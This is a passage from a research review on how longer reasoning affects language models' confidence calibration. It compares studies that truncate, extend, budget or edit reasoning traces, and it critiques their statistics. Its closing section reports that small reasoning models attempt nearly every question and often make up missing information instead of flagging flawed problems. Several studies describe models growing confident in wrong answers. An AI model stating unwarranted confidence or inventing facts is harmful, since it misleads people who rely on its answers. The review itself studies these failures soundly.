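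| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | The point at which a finished trace ends | The question, the model and the text before the cut |
| Forcing | The model has to continue after it tries to stop | The question, the model and the original trace |
| Setting a budget | A token limit or effort level | The question and the model |
| Prompting | An instruction to reason briefly or at length | The question and the model |
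| Natural length | Nothing, since the researcher only sorts traces by length | The model |

Sorting traces by natural length compares different questions, so differences in difficulty can distort the result. The other methods use the same questions at every length.

### Cutting a finished trace

Yoon and colleagues collected responses from reasoning and chat models on the two factual datasets in their study, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. They cut off each trace at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and had the model give its answer and confidence at each point. They chose factual questions because shortening the trace hardly changes accuracy on them.

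In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, wherever its reasoning trace was cut off. Its confidence rose after the trace mentioned that Cleisthenes created the Council of 500, fell when Pericles came up as a possible answer, and rose again after the trace ruled him out.

On TriviaQA, straight lines fitted to each model's 11 ECE values had slopes between −0.005 and −0.016 for the four reasoning models and between −0.003 and +0.004 for the four chat models. The corresponding AUROC slopes were between 0.005 and 0.026 for the reasoning models and close to zero for the chat models. Judging by their size, these slopes appear to be changes per tenth of a trace, which would mean the reasoning models' ECE fell by roughly 0.05 to 0.16 from start to finish. On NonambigQA, the chat models had their best Brier scores before they had written any reasoning.

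Yoon and colleagues give full results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with no reasoning trace and with its whole trace. The fifth column is accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest mean confidence consistent with those two numbers.

| Dataset | Trace | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | None | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.847 | 0.206 | 0.689 |
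| | Full | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | None | 0.457 | 0.359 | 0.816 | 0.365 | 0.618 |
| | Full | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.686 | 0.241 | 0.749 |

Accuracy rose by only about 3 points on each dataset, while ECE fell by 0.11 and 0.16, so the model became less confident as it thought. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. This is the cleanest evidence that a longer trace can improve calibration, because the questions, the weights and the earlier text stayed the same.

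The improvement may be less steady than the straight lines suggest. For this model on TriviaQA, the fitted slope of −0.007 implies that ECE fell by 0.07 in total, but it fell by 0.108 between the first and last points, so some of the drop probably came in a jump. If the jump was at the start, part of it may only undo the harm done by an empty trace, which lowered accuracy in several models in *S1Arena-MM*. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they treat the 11 points as independent even though each cut contains all the text of the previous one. The experiment covers only factual questions, so it doesn't show what happens on mathematics, where a cut can remove the working that the answer depends on.

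Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, ran a similar experiment on problems with many right answers. Models had to list every valid timetable for a set of courses, or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. In the set {18, 25, 16, 45, 48, 40, 38, 14, 22, 8}, for example, five subsets add up to 62. After answering, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Guan and colleagues compared that rating with recall, the share of valid solutions the model had found. A model that listed one of the five subsets and gave 95% confidence would count as badly overconfident.

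In one experiment, the reasoning models' traces were stopped after set numbers of rounds of reflection, and the answer was recorded at each point. With more rounds, recall rose but confidence fell, as confidence also did in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

How overconfident these models were depends on how they understood the question. Guan and colleagues asked about confidence in the proposed answer. A model could take this to mean confidence that its listed solutions are valid, not that the list is complete. On the subset problems, 86% of the solutions Qwen3-8B listed with thinking on were valid, but it found only 21% of all valid solutions. Its ECE against recall was 0.68, so its mean confidence was at most 0.90, close to that 86%. On the timetables, only 55% of its solutions were valid and its mean confidence was at most 0.87, so it was probably overconfident on either reading.

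### Forcing a model to continue

Making a reasoning model think longer did not reliably improve its calibration when Yoon and colleagues tested it. They added "Wait," whenever the model had finished thinking and let it continue, a method that Muennighoff and colleagues had used to raise accuracy on competition mathematics. Yoon and colleagues suggest that gains in calibration over the course of a trace come from the quality of the thinking, not its quantity.

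This result is compatible with the one from cutting traces, since calibration may improve until the model has considered the alternatives it can think of, then level off.

Guan and colleagues got a more positive result with a more specific cue. After a chat model gave its first answer, they added "Wait, there may be other solutions." Precision and recall both rose, and overconfidence fell slightly. But unlike the plain "Wait," this cue suggests that the model's list may be incomplete, which is a reason for the model to lower its confidence even if it does no more work.

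Continuing can also make an answer worse. In a separate test, Guan and colleagues asked models to recheck their whole answer and correct or extend it. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini kept only 10% of the valid timetables from its first answer, while the chat model GPT-4o mini kept 34%. Qwen3-8B found few new solutions, which made up 2.5% of all valid timetables with thinking on and 0.2% with thinking off.

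### Setting a larger budget

Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini at low, medium and high effort, estimated how many thinking tokens each level corresponded to, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet matching limits. They left out DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking because they had too little control over how long those models thought. The questions came from GPQA, StrategyQA, SimpleQA and two easier multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions on many subjects).

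Averaged over both models and all the datasets, more effort brought higher accuracy and better calibration, which is not what the paper's headline claim would lead a reader to expect. The result differed between datasets:

- On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5 points.
- On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already high, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by considerably more.

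Confidence seems to have risen on both GPQA and SimpleQA, the two datasets where ECE changed. If the models were overconfident at every level of confidence, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so it rose by about 5.3 points on GPQA. Accuracy rose twice as much, which narrowed the gap between them. On SimpleQA, confidence rose while accuracy barely moved, so the gap widened. More effort may have affected confidence in much the same way on both datasets, with ECE rising or falling depending on how much accuracy changed.

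The models also failed more often to give a usable answer at higher effort, especially on GPQA, where Mei and colleagues attribute the formatting errors to scientific notation and equations. The low-effort and high-effort scores therefore don't cover exactly the same questions.

### The link between accuracy and ECE

The GPQA result fits a wider pattern in the same study, in which ECE tended to be higher on datasets where accuracy was lower. Mei and colleagues measured the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the five datasets for each of four reasoning models. It was −1 for Gemini, nearly as strong for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 (about −0.96 for R1), and −0.69 for Claude. They read this as a sign of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated model should have a low ECE whether its accuracy is high or low.

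A model that always gives the same high confidence would produce a correlation of −1, because each extra point of accuracy takes a point off its ECE. But the correlation can't show how close a model is to that extreme. Suppose a model is overconfident everywhere and its mean confidence follows its accuracy according to *c̄* = *α* + *βa*. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\bar c-a=\alpha-(1-\beta)\,a .$$

This is a straight line with slope −(1 − *β*), which is negative for any *β* below 1. The correlation is therefore −1 both for a model that ignores difficulty completely (*β* = 0) and for one that adjusts almost perfectly (*β* = 0.9). The slope would distinguish them, since it would be −1 for the first and −0.1 for the second. Each correlation also rests on only five datasets.

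The pattern still matters for experiments on length, because more thinking can lower ECE just by raising accuracy.

### Questions the model never gets right

To remove the effect of accuracy, Mei and colleagues looked at the questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so ECE reduces to mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|0-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|=\bar c .$$

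From low to high effort, o3-mini's confidence in answers that were wrong each time rose by 7 points, and Claude's rose by 2 points.

This is the study's best evidence that extra thinking can raise confidence without good reason, and it is worrying for anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to check. It doesn't show that calibration got worse overall, though, because the researchers chose the questions based on whether the model got them right. For example, a model could give 80% confidence to every answer at low effort and get 50 of 100 questions right, then give 87% at high effort and get 65 right. Its confidence would have risen by 7 points on the 35 questions it never got right, but its ECE over all 100 questions would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.22.

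The analysis also doesn't report how much confidence rose on questions that the model always gets right. If it rose by 7 points there too, the model became more confident about everything. If it rose by 15, confidence became a better guide to which answers are wrong, even though confidence in the wrong answers rose too. Mei and colleagues didn't report AUROC, which would distinguish between these cases.

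### Overrating the evidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget in much finer steps, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They took 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, which label many findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked the model to guess each statement's hidden label. They repeated the test with the International Agency for Research on Cancer's ratings of how strong the evidence is that substances and exposures cause cancer.

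Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without thinking to a peak of 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, but slowly recovered beyond about 8,000 tokens, reaching 41.7% at the maximum. Accuracy on the cancer ratings dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to think. Lacombe and colleagues also report that the model's overconfidence grew from 6% without thinking to 21.3% at 384 tokens on the climate statements, and from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens on the cancer ratings.

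Lacombe and colleagues use "overconfidence" differently from the other studies. They turned the climate labels into numbers, from 0 for low to 3 for very high, and compared the average of the model's guesses with the average of the experts' labels. A model that guesses "very high" where the experts wrote "medium" overrates the scientific evidence, but it may have only 30% confidence in its guess. Because the researchers didn't ask the model how confident it was in its guesses, the experiment can't show whether thinking made it a worse judge of its own answers.

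It does suggest that a moderate amount of thinking made this model overstate how settled the science is, which could mislead people who ask it about climate or health. The evidence for the claim that more thinking consistently hurts is weaker. With 300 statements, the standard error of an accuracy near 42% is almost 3 points, so the early gain of 3.3 points could be chance. The later fall of 6 points from the starting level is harder to dismiss, but at the largest budget it had disappeared. When the model could search the web, it got 88.3% right, so what it mostly lacked was information. (The labels are published along with the statements, so it may simply have found them.)

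### Ranges instead of percentages

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, did test how well models judge their own estimates, using newer models and a different form of confidence. They asked nine reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious or the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each question, the model gave a best estimate and a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The researchers used low, medium and high effort where the model allowed it.

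The intervals were much too narrow, containing the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort level. At higher effort, they got wider relative to the estimates (*p* = 0.001), but not enough to contain the true value noticeably more often. Pooled across the reasoning models, effort had no significant effect on how often they did so (*p* = 0.25) or on a score that combines the accuracy of the estimate with the width of the interval (*p* = 0.22). The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

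The comparison between effort levels has a serious selection problem, because some models answered far fewer questions at low effort. The table gives the results at low, medium and high effort, except for Gemini 3 Pro, for which Hobor and colleagues have no medium result.

| Model | Unusable answers (%) | Median error of the estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8 → 14.5 → 0.0 | 5.9 → 25.7 → 24.2 |
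| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5 → 0.0 | 15.9 → 20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8 → 12.0 → 13.2 | 70.6 → 39.0 → 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 → 1.5 → 1.8 | 23.6 → 22.9 → 22.9 |

At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner usually used its whole 2,000-token budget on thinking and returned no answer. It answered only about 45 of the 400 questions, probably the easy ones, which would explain why its error appears to quadruple with more thinking. Gemini 3 Pro shows a milder version of the same effect. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus are more trustworthy because their share of unusable answers changed less with effort. GPT-5.2's estimates improved a lot from low to medium effort and hardly at all after that, and Claude's didn't change.

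Most of the unusable answers from the other models were refusals or requests for clarification, which can be sensible when a model can't answer the question. A calibration score computed only on the usable answers gives no credit for this. Even with these problems, none of the models came close to 95% at any effort level.

### Asking for longer reasoning in the prompt

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that calibration first improves and then deteriorates as a model reasons for longer. They varied the length of reasoning in two Meta chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, with prompts that ranged from asking for a direct answer to asking the model to work through several approaches and check the result. The models then rated their confidence from 0 to 1. The 47 questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A,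 each had a tempting wrong answer.

The experiment is too small and incomplete to support the general claim. Hiremath and Hiremath ran the 70B model only without reasoning, so all their results on reasoning length come from the 8B model. They asked each question three times, but only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence. They acknowledge that an uncertain model may give unusable responses more often, which would make the remaining answers look more confident.

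The published ECE values also can't be right if they were computed on the same answers as the other columns. The table shows the published figures for the 8B model, along with mean confidence, which is accuracy plus the gap.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Mean confidence | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
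| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. With 95.4% mean confidence and 46.1% accuracy, ECE has to be at least 0.493, but the published value is less than a tenth of that. The other rows and the result for the 70B model have the same problem. The rise and fall in ECE that the argument relies on is therefore not usable evidence.

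The remaining columns show that the model was almost certain of its answers whatever the instruction. When it reasoned, its mean confidence rose by only about 3 points, while its accuracy rose from 46% to between 65% and 74%. Overconfidence was therefore greatest with no reasoning and roughly halved with light or heavy reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath estimate that they had only 40 to 50 valid responses per length, so the differences between light, medium and heavy reasoning could easily be noise.

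### Long traces and hard questions

The simplest way to study length is to let a model think without a length limit and compare its long traces with its short ones. Zeng and colleagues did this for their chat and reasoning models on two science question sets, GPQA and SuperGPQA. Longer traces had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, and confidence fell especially far in DeepSeek-R1. ECE hardly changed with length up to about 10,000 tokens. Beyond that it rose modestly in the smaller models, while R1's stayed lower, probably because its confidence had fallen further.

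Difficulty alone could make both accuracy and confidence fall as thinking gets longer, because models think longer on harder questions and get more of them wrong. These trends therefore don't show that long thinking makes models less accurate or less confident. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right when it writes 2,000 tokens, but would get 85% right with 1,000. On hard questions, it gets 50% right when it writes 10,000 tokens, but would get 35% right with 5,000. More thinking improves its accuracy on both kinds of question, yet its long traces are right much less often than its short ones.

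Guan and colleagues' study has the same weakness. They found a strong negative correlation between the length of a trace and the model's confidence, and concluded that longer reasoning makes models more cautious. But some of their problems have many more solutions than others, so listing them all takes longer. They also found that the reasoning models' confidence fell as the problems got harder, while the chat models' confidence stayed high. Difficulty alone could therefore explain the correlation. Their experiment with interrupted traces is better evidence for the same conclusion, because it makes its comparisons within each problem.

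Natural length is still informative about how well a model recognises difficulty. ECE stayed flat in Zeng and colleagues' results because confidence fell about as much as accuracy over most of the range. A user might treat an unusually long trace as a warning sign. Measuring the effect of length itself would require several traces of different lengths for the same question, and even then one trace could be longer because the model ran into trouble.

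### Which findings really conflict?

Several of the contradictions disappear once we account for the studies' methods. Zeng and colleagues found lower confidence in longer traces, and Mei and colleagues found higher confidence with more effort, but both can be true of the same model. It might give 60% confidence to hard questions and 90% to easy ones, then raise both numbers by 5 points when it gets a larger budget. Lacombe and colleagues' result concerns the model's view of scientific evidence, so it doesn't contradict findings about a model's confidence in its own answers. Hiremath and Hiremath's usable numbers agree with the GPQA result, since confidence rose a little, accuracy rose more, and the gap between them shrank.

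Guan and colleagues' comparison of chat and reasoning models also challenges Mei and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. In all three families, the reasoning model's ECE was at least 18% lower than the chat model's, and the OpenAI reasoning model's was below 0.10. But in two of the three pairs (GPT-4o mini with o4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3 with R1), the models were trained separately, so thinking length is only one of the differences between them.

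Two findings on factual questions still conflict. Yoon and colleagues saw reasoning models become less confident as they thought, while Mei and colleagues saw o3-mini and Claude become more confident. Both groups asked for stated confidence and held the questions fixed. The difference could come from the range of thinking lengths, because Yoon and colleagues started from no thinking, whereas Mei and colleagues' lowest setting already included some. Confidence might fall early in a trace, as alternatives come up, and rise later as the model settles on an answer. The difference could also come from the models or from the form of the confidence, since Yoon and colleagues used ten classes and Mei and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 100.

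SimpleQA's difficulty may also be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. In *CALIBER*, models trained for good calibration became much less confident after thinking on the same benchmark, including on questions they got wrong.

A direct test would run the same reasoning models on SimpleQA and an easier trivia set, both with truncated reasoning traces and with several thinking budgets. It would need to elicit confidence in the same format each time and report mean confidence and AUROC alongside ECE.

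## Why would longer thinking make confidence more or less accurate?

Yoon and colleagues attribute better calibration to what reasoning models do in their traces, such as trying other answers and backtracking, while Hiremath and Hiremath attribute overconfidence to an early guess that shapes everything the model writes afterwards.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Considering other answers | Confidence falls when a rival answer looks plausible and recovers when the model rules it out | Deleting the rivals from finished traces made both ECE and AUROC worse |
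| Hedging phrases | The model's own "maybe" and "I think" lower the confidence it states | Deleting the hedges made ECE worse but AUROC better |
| Explicit reasoning about confidence | Confidence is more accurate after a passage that assesses it | Deleting the passage made little difference |
| Lock-in on an early guess | Confidence rises with length while the answer stays the same, right or wrong | Models' beliefs tend to drift further in the direction they started |
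| Double counting | Confidence rises with each supporting statement, even if all of them rest on one premise | Indirect, from errors that recur across samples |

### Editing finished traces

Yoon and colleagues took traces that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, removed one type of content at a time, and had the same model give an answer and a confidence based on the remaining text. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI chat model, made the edits that required rewriting. The researchers checked 100 edited traces of each kind, and 91 of those without hedges and all 100 of those without alternatives met their criteria.

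In one published example, the question is which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. In the original trace, the model thinks of Denmark, considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and ends up "fairly confident" but not certain. The version without hedges still considers the other countries, but without expressing doubt. The version without alternatives includes only the statement that the order is associated with Denmark and its royal family.

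| Trace | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.785 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.835 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.892 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
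| No trace | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.847 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy was almost the same in the four versions with a trace, so these differences come from the model's confidence. Removing the alternatives did the most harm, nearly quadrupling ECE on TriviaQA to slightly above its level with no trace. A trace with only reasons in favour of the answer thus did almost nothing to correct the model's overconfidence, although it still helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones.

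In the published example, removing the alternatives also removed the hedges and most of the text. A fairer comparison is with the version without hedges, since neither has much hedging left. ECE was higher without alternatives than without hedges (0.161 vs. 0.109), and AUROC was lower (0.734 vs. 0.837). The alternatives therefore seem to matter in their own right, unless the shorter text is responsible.

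Removing the passage about confidence, which the researchers had to make R1-Distill write, had much less effect. It changed ECE by about as much as resampling the questions would and lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03. Most of the useful doubt therefore seems to arise while the model thinks about the question itself.

These experiments show which parts of a trace affect the confidence a model states after reading it, but not whether searching for more alternatives would make a model better calibrated.

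### Why do hedges help ECE and hurt AUROC?

Without hedges, the model stated either 95% or 65% for nearly every TriviaQA answer. Yoon and colleagues report that the 95% answers were generally right and the 65% answers generally wrong. Their published scores allow a rough reconstruction. Suppose the model used only those two levels and was overconfident at both. Its mean confidence was then 0.726 + 0.109 = 0.835, which means that it gave 95% to about 62% of its answers and 65% to the rest. With two levels, AUROC has a simple form,

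$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\tfrac12\,(1+h_{\text{right}}-h_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where *h* is the share of right or wrong answers that received the higher level. An AUROC of 0.837 then implies that the model was right on about 94% of its 95% answers and on about 38% of its 65% answers. This predicts a Brier score of 0.152, close to the published 0.154, so the reconstruction is probably about right.

Nearly all the ECE comes from the answers the model gave 65% confidence, of which about 38% were correct. The model still separated right answers from wrong ones quite well. Changing the 65% to 38% would remove most of the error.

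The hedges in the original trace lowered the model's confidence overall, which reduced ECE because the model was overconfident. But models also hedge when they are right, as in the Danish example, so some right answers received too little confidence and AUROC fell. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC without hedges to the use of only two confidence levels. As with the exam questions, that can't be the whole explanation, because two levels give a high AUROC only if they do well at separating right answers from wrong ones.

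GPT-4.1 may also have raised AUROC by adding some of its own knowledge to the edited traces. In the example, it replaced the model's statement that it recalled no such order in Sweden or Norway with a statement that none existed. Such edits would raise AUROC if GPT-4.1 made them more often when the answer was right.

### Showing chat models how to think slowly

If the content of the trace improves calibration, a chat model should also become better calibrated by writing a similar trace. Yoon and colleagues gave three chat models three examples of R1-Distill's thinking on other TriviaQA questions and asked them to reason in the same way.

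ECE fell and AUROC rose for every model on both datasets. The largest change was in GLM-4, whose ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. However, this test used the two-round prompt as its baseline. GLM-4 was better calibrated when it gave its answer and confidence in one message, so the table gives both baselines.

| Dataset | Chat model | ECE: one message / two messages / with examples | AUROC: one message / two messages / with examples |
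|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 | 0.129 / 0.135 / 0.091 | 0.769 / 0.714 / 0.784 |
| | GLM-4 | 0.084 / 0.150 / 0.029 | 0.675 / 0.631 / 0.796 |
| | EXAONE-3.5 | 0.130 / 0.118 / 0.096 | 0.749 / 0.712 / 0.798 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5 | 0.297 / 0.309 / 0.269 | 0.720 / 0.658 / 0.696 |
| | GLM-4 | 0.246 / 0.338 / 0.126 | 0.643 / 0.573 / 0.715 |
| | EXAONE-3.5 | 0.302 / 0.326 / 0.279 | 0.721 / 0.670 / 0.759 |

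Compared with the one-message baseline, the examples still lowered ECE in all six cases and raised AUROC in five. On TriviaQA, GLM-4 with examples matched the ECE of its reasoning counterpart GLM-Z1, and on NonambigQA its ECE was much lower (0.126 versus 0.209). So a model doesn't need reasoning training to get much of the benefit.

The experiment doesn't show which feature of the examples helped. The examples showed the models how to explore alternatives, but probably also how to sound unsure, and a model that copied the tone would state lower confidence whether or not it had checked anything. The rise in AUROC suggests that tone doesn't explain all of the improvement. A control with three examples of ordinary, linear reasoning would have helped to settle the question.

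### How an early guess could lock in

Hiremath and Hiremath describe a mechanism they call hypothesis lock-in, which would make confidence less accurate as thinking gets longer. One of their test questions asks how many days a frog takes to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slides back 2 metres each night. The answer is 8, because the frog reaches the top on the eighth day before it can slide back. A model that starts from the tempting answer of 10 might write that the frog gains 1 metre a day, that 10 metres therefore take 10 days, and that 10 × 1 = 10 confirms this. Each step agrees with the guess because the guess influenced what the model wrote. If the model then treats that agreement as evidence, it becomes more confident in 10 without having tested it.

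In their formal version, the model draws a first guess *h*₀, writes each token *R*ᵢ of the trace given the question, the guess and the earlier tokens, and then states an answer and a confidence. If *V* is the set of tokens that support the guess, the share of supporting tokens after *t* steps is

$$C_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbf 1[R_i\in V].$$

The argument needs three conditions:

- The chance that the next token supports the guess never falls as the trace grows.
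- The stated confidence is a function *g* of *C*, and a higher *C* never lowers it.
- The final answer is right exactly when the first guess was right.

Under the first condition, the expected share of supporting tokens can't fall as the trace gets longer. The second condition is meant to make the same true of mean confidence, and the third keeps accuracy fixed. If the first guess is wrong with probability *ε*, accuracy stays at 1 − *ε*, so mean confidence minus accuracy can't fall either.

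The argument has mathematical gaps. A higher average *C* doesn't guarantee a higher average *g*(*C*) unless *g* is a straight line or the whole distribution of *C* shifts upwards. The first condition also allows the chance of a supporting token to stay constant, in which case a longer trace adds no confidence on average. The appendix treats that chance as constant in one place.

The model also doesn't produce the pattern Hiremath and Hiremath set out to explain, in which calibration improves at first and then deteriorates. They attribute the early improvement to the correction of simple errors, but the third condition rules out corrections. With accuracy fixed and confidence rising, calibration could improve at first only if the language model started out underconfident, and their Llama model was already very overconfident without any reasoning.

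None of the three conditions was measured. Hiremath and Hiremath report that the model gave a wrong answer to a logic question with full confidence when it reasoned briefly, as lock-in predicts. But accuracy rose by 19 to 28 points when the model reasoned, so many answers weren't fixed by the first guess. They present the account as stylised and accept that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through.

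### Do models drift in the direction they started?

Lock-in has a consequence that researchers can test without knowing the right answers. A rational reasoner who expects to be more confident after thinking should already be more confident now. Its future changes of mind therefore can't be predictable from its current belief. If *b* is the belief before reasoning and *Δb* the change, then for every starting value *p*

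$$\mathbb E[\Delta b\mid b=p]=0 .$$

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Martingale Score* by fitting a straight line to the change in belief, *Δb*, against the starting belief, *b*. A positive slope, which they call belief entrenchment, means beliefs that start high tend to rise more, or fall less, than beliefs that start low. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each reasoning step from 0 to 1. The questions covered event forecasts, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper.

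The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. On forecasts, a belief that started at 80% would gain about 2 points more per reasoning step than one that started at 30%. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings of the starting belief would push the slope down, so they can't explain positive values. A system prompt that told the models to question their beliefs hardly changed the average slope (0.072, compared with 0.075 without a system prompt).

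This is better evidence for lock-in than the Llama experiment, but another model inferred the beliefs from the text. A model that opens with a cautious sentence and builds up to its view would show a positive slope even if its view never changed. Drift doesn't have to harm calibration, since a belief that starts out too cautious should become stronger. On forecasts, though, set-ups with steeper slopes tended to have worse Brier scores.

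He and colleagues did not examine reasoning models systematically, so their study provides little evidence about them. DeepSeek R1 was among the six models, and without a system prompt its slope was lower than DeepSeek-V3's in all three domains (0.021 versus 0.034 on forecasts). However, these slopes are per step, and drift can add up over R1's longer traces.

Welch and colleagues showed a more extreme version in a small demonstration. They had a model reason and answer several times in one conversation, with all its earlier traces and answers still in view. After one round, the probability of the answer tokens was close to 1, but the model was no more accurate. Token probability saturates easily after a trace, so stated confidence may behave differently.

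*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) points out that a model's prior beliefs can enter at two stages, when it writes the reasoning and when it draws an answer from it. The slopes reported by He and colleagues combine the effects of both stages. Yoon and colleagues' edited traces isolate the second stage, because the model did not write the final text. Reading only the supporting reasons in those traces raised the model's confidence.

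### Five reasons that rest on one mistake

Suppose a model has to say who designed a town hall, and two architects are equally likely at first. It half-remembers that the building dates from the 1910s, which is wrong. If the date were right, there would be a 90% chance that architect A designed it. If not, the chance would be 20%. The model is 60% sure of the date, so its confidence in A should be

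$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2=0.62 .$$

Now the model writes down five reasons for choosing A: A worked in the town in the 1910s, the style suits that decade, the other architect had retired by then, the council of that time had hired A before, and A was using the same stone. All five depend on the date. If the model already took these facts into account in its 90%, writing them out adds no evidence, so its confidence should still be 62%.

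A model that treats the reasons as independent will multiply their odds. Odds of 0.62 to 0.38 are about 1.63 to 1, so five independent reasons of that strength would give 1.63⁵, or about 11.6 to 1.

| Reasons counted as independent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in A | 62% | 73% | 81% | 92% |
| Justified confidence in A | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The longer the model thinks, the more overconfident it becomes, even if each reason follows correctly from the date. Researchers who study how people form beliefs call this error correlation neglect, and *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) examines a related problem in language models.

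Checking the date could lower the model's confidence in A, whereas adding another reason that assumes the date can only raise it. If the model found the correct date, its confidence would rise to 90% or fall to 20%. Before the check, it should expect to end up at 62% on average, as the rule that He and colleagues test requires.

Some direct evidence suggests that a model's errors support one another. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 TriviaQA questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These counts are very small and come from separate responses, but statements within one trace should be even less independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in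 its context.

### People also grow surer with time

Mei and colleagues compare their finding about wrong answers with human behaviour. They cite psychological research on deductive reasoning in which people reported higher confidence when they had more time to think, even if their answers didn't change.

Koriat (2008) seems to contradict the deduction research, finding that people are more confident in answers that come to mind quickly, whether or not they are correct. Both findings can be true, because Koriat compares different answers, while the deduction research looks at how extra time affects confidence in the same answer. Similarly, reasoning models are less confident on questions that produce long traces, but at higher effort, o3-mini became more confident in answers that stayed wrong.

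The comparison makes the result less surprising but doesn't explain it. Someone who thinks for longer may count the same evidence twice, or may just assume that the extra effort helped. Mei and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning reinforces a model's mistaken line of thought, but they measured only the change in confidence.

### Can both accounts be right?

Thinking might improve calibration where checking can find errors, and worsen it where the model lacks the fact it needs. A model can check a calculation in several ways, but if it never learned a fact, thinking longer mostly produces more sentences that fit its guess. This explanation would fit Mei and colleagues' budget experiment, where more effort lowered ECE on science questions but raised it on SimpleQA's obscure facts.

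Other results don't fit this division. R1-Distill became less confident and better calibrated as it thought about trivia, and the models in *CALIBER* also lost confidence on SimpleQA. Trying to recall a fact it lacks can still give a model reason to doubt its answer, because the attempt may fail or produce another answer that seems just as plausible.

Whether the trace contains anything that counts against the answer may matter more. Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment kept the same questions and model, and accuracy barely changed, yet on TriviaQA the upper limit on mean confidence was 0.77 with alternatives in the trace and 0.89 without them. On this view, lock-in happens when nothing in the trace challenges the first guess. Missing knowledge would make that more likely but not inevitable.

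Guan and colleagues' cue about other solutions and Mei and colleagues' request to find flaws both tended to reduce overconfidence, whereas a plain "Wait" and a neutral review did not do so reliably. Part of that difference may come just from the first two prompts hinting that the answer is wrong. He and colleagues tried debates in which two copies of a model argued opposite sides. On forecasts, none of the 18 debate set-ups had a slope significantly different from zero, but on paper decisions the slopes were often steeper than for a single model.

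## Do reasoning models know when a question is too hard or has no answer?

Small open reasoning models abstain less often than comparable chat models. They attempt nearly every factual question, and when a problem lacks essential information, they often make it up. OpenAI's o1 is a partial exception. Several experiments suggest that models often detect flaws in a question but answer it anyway.

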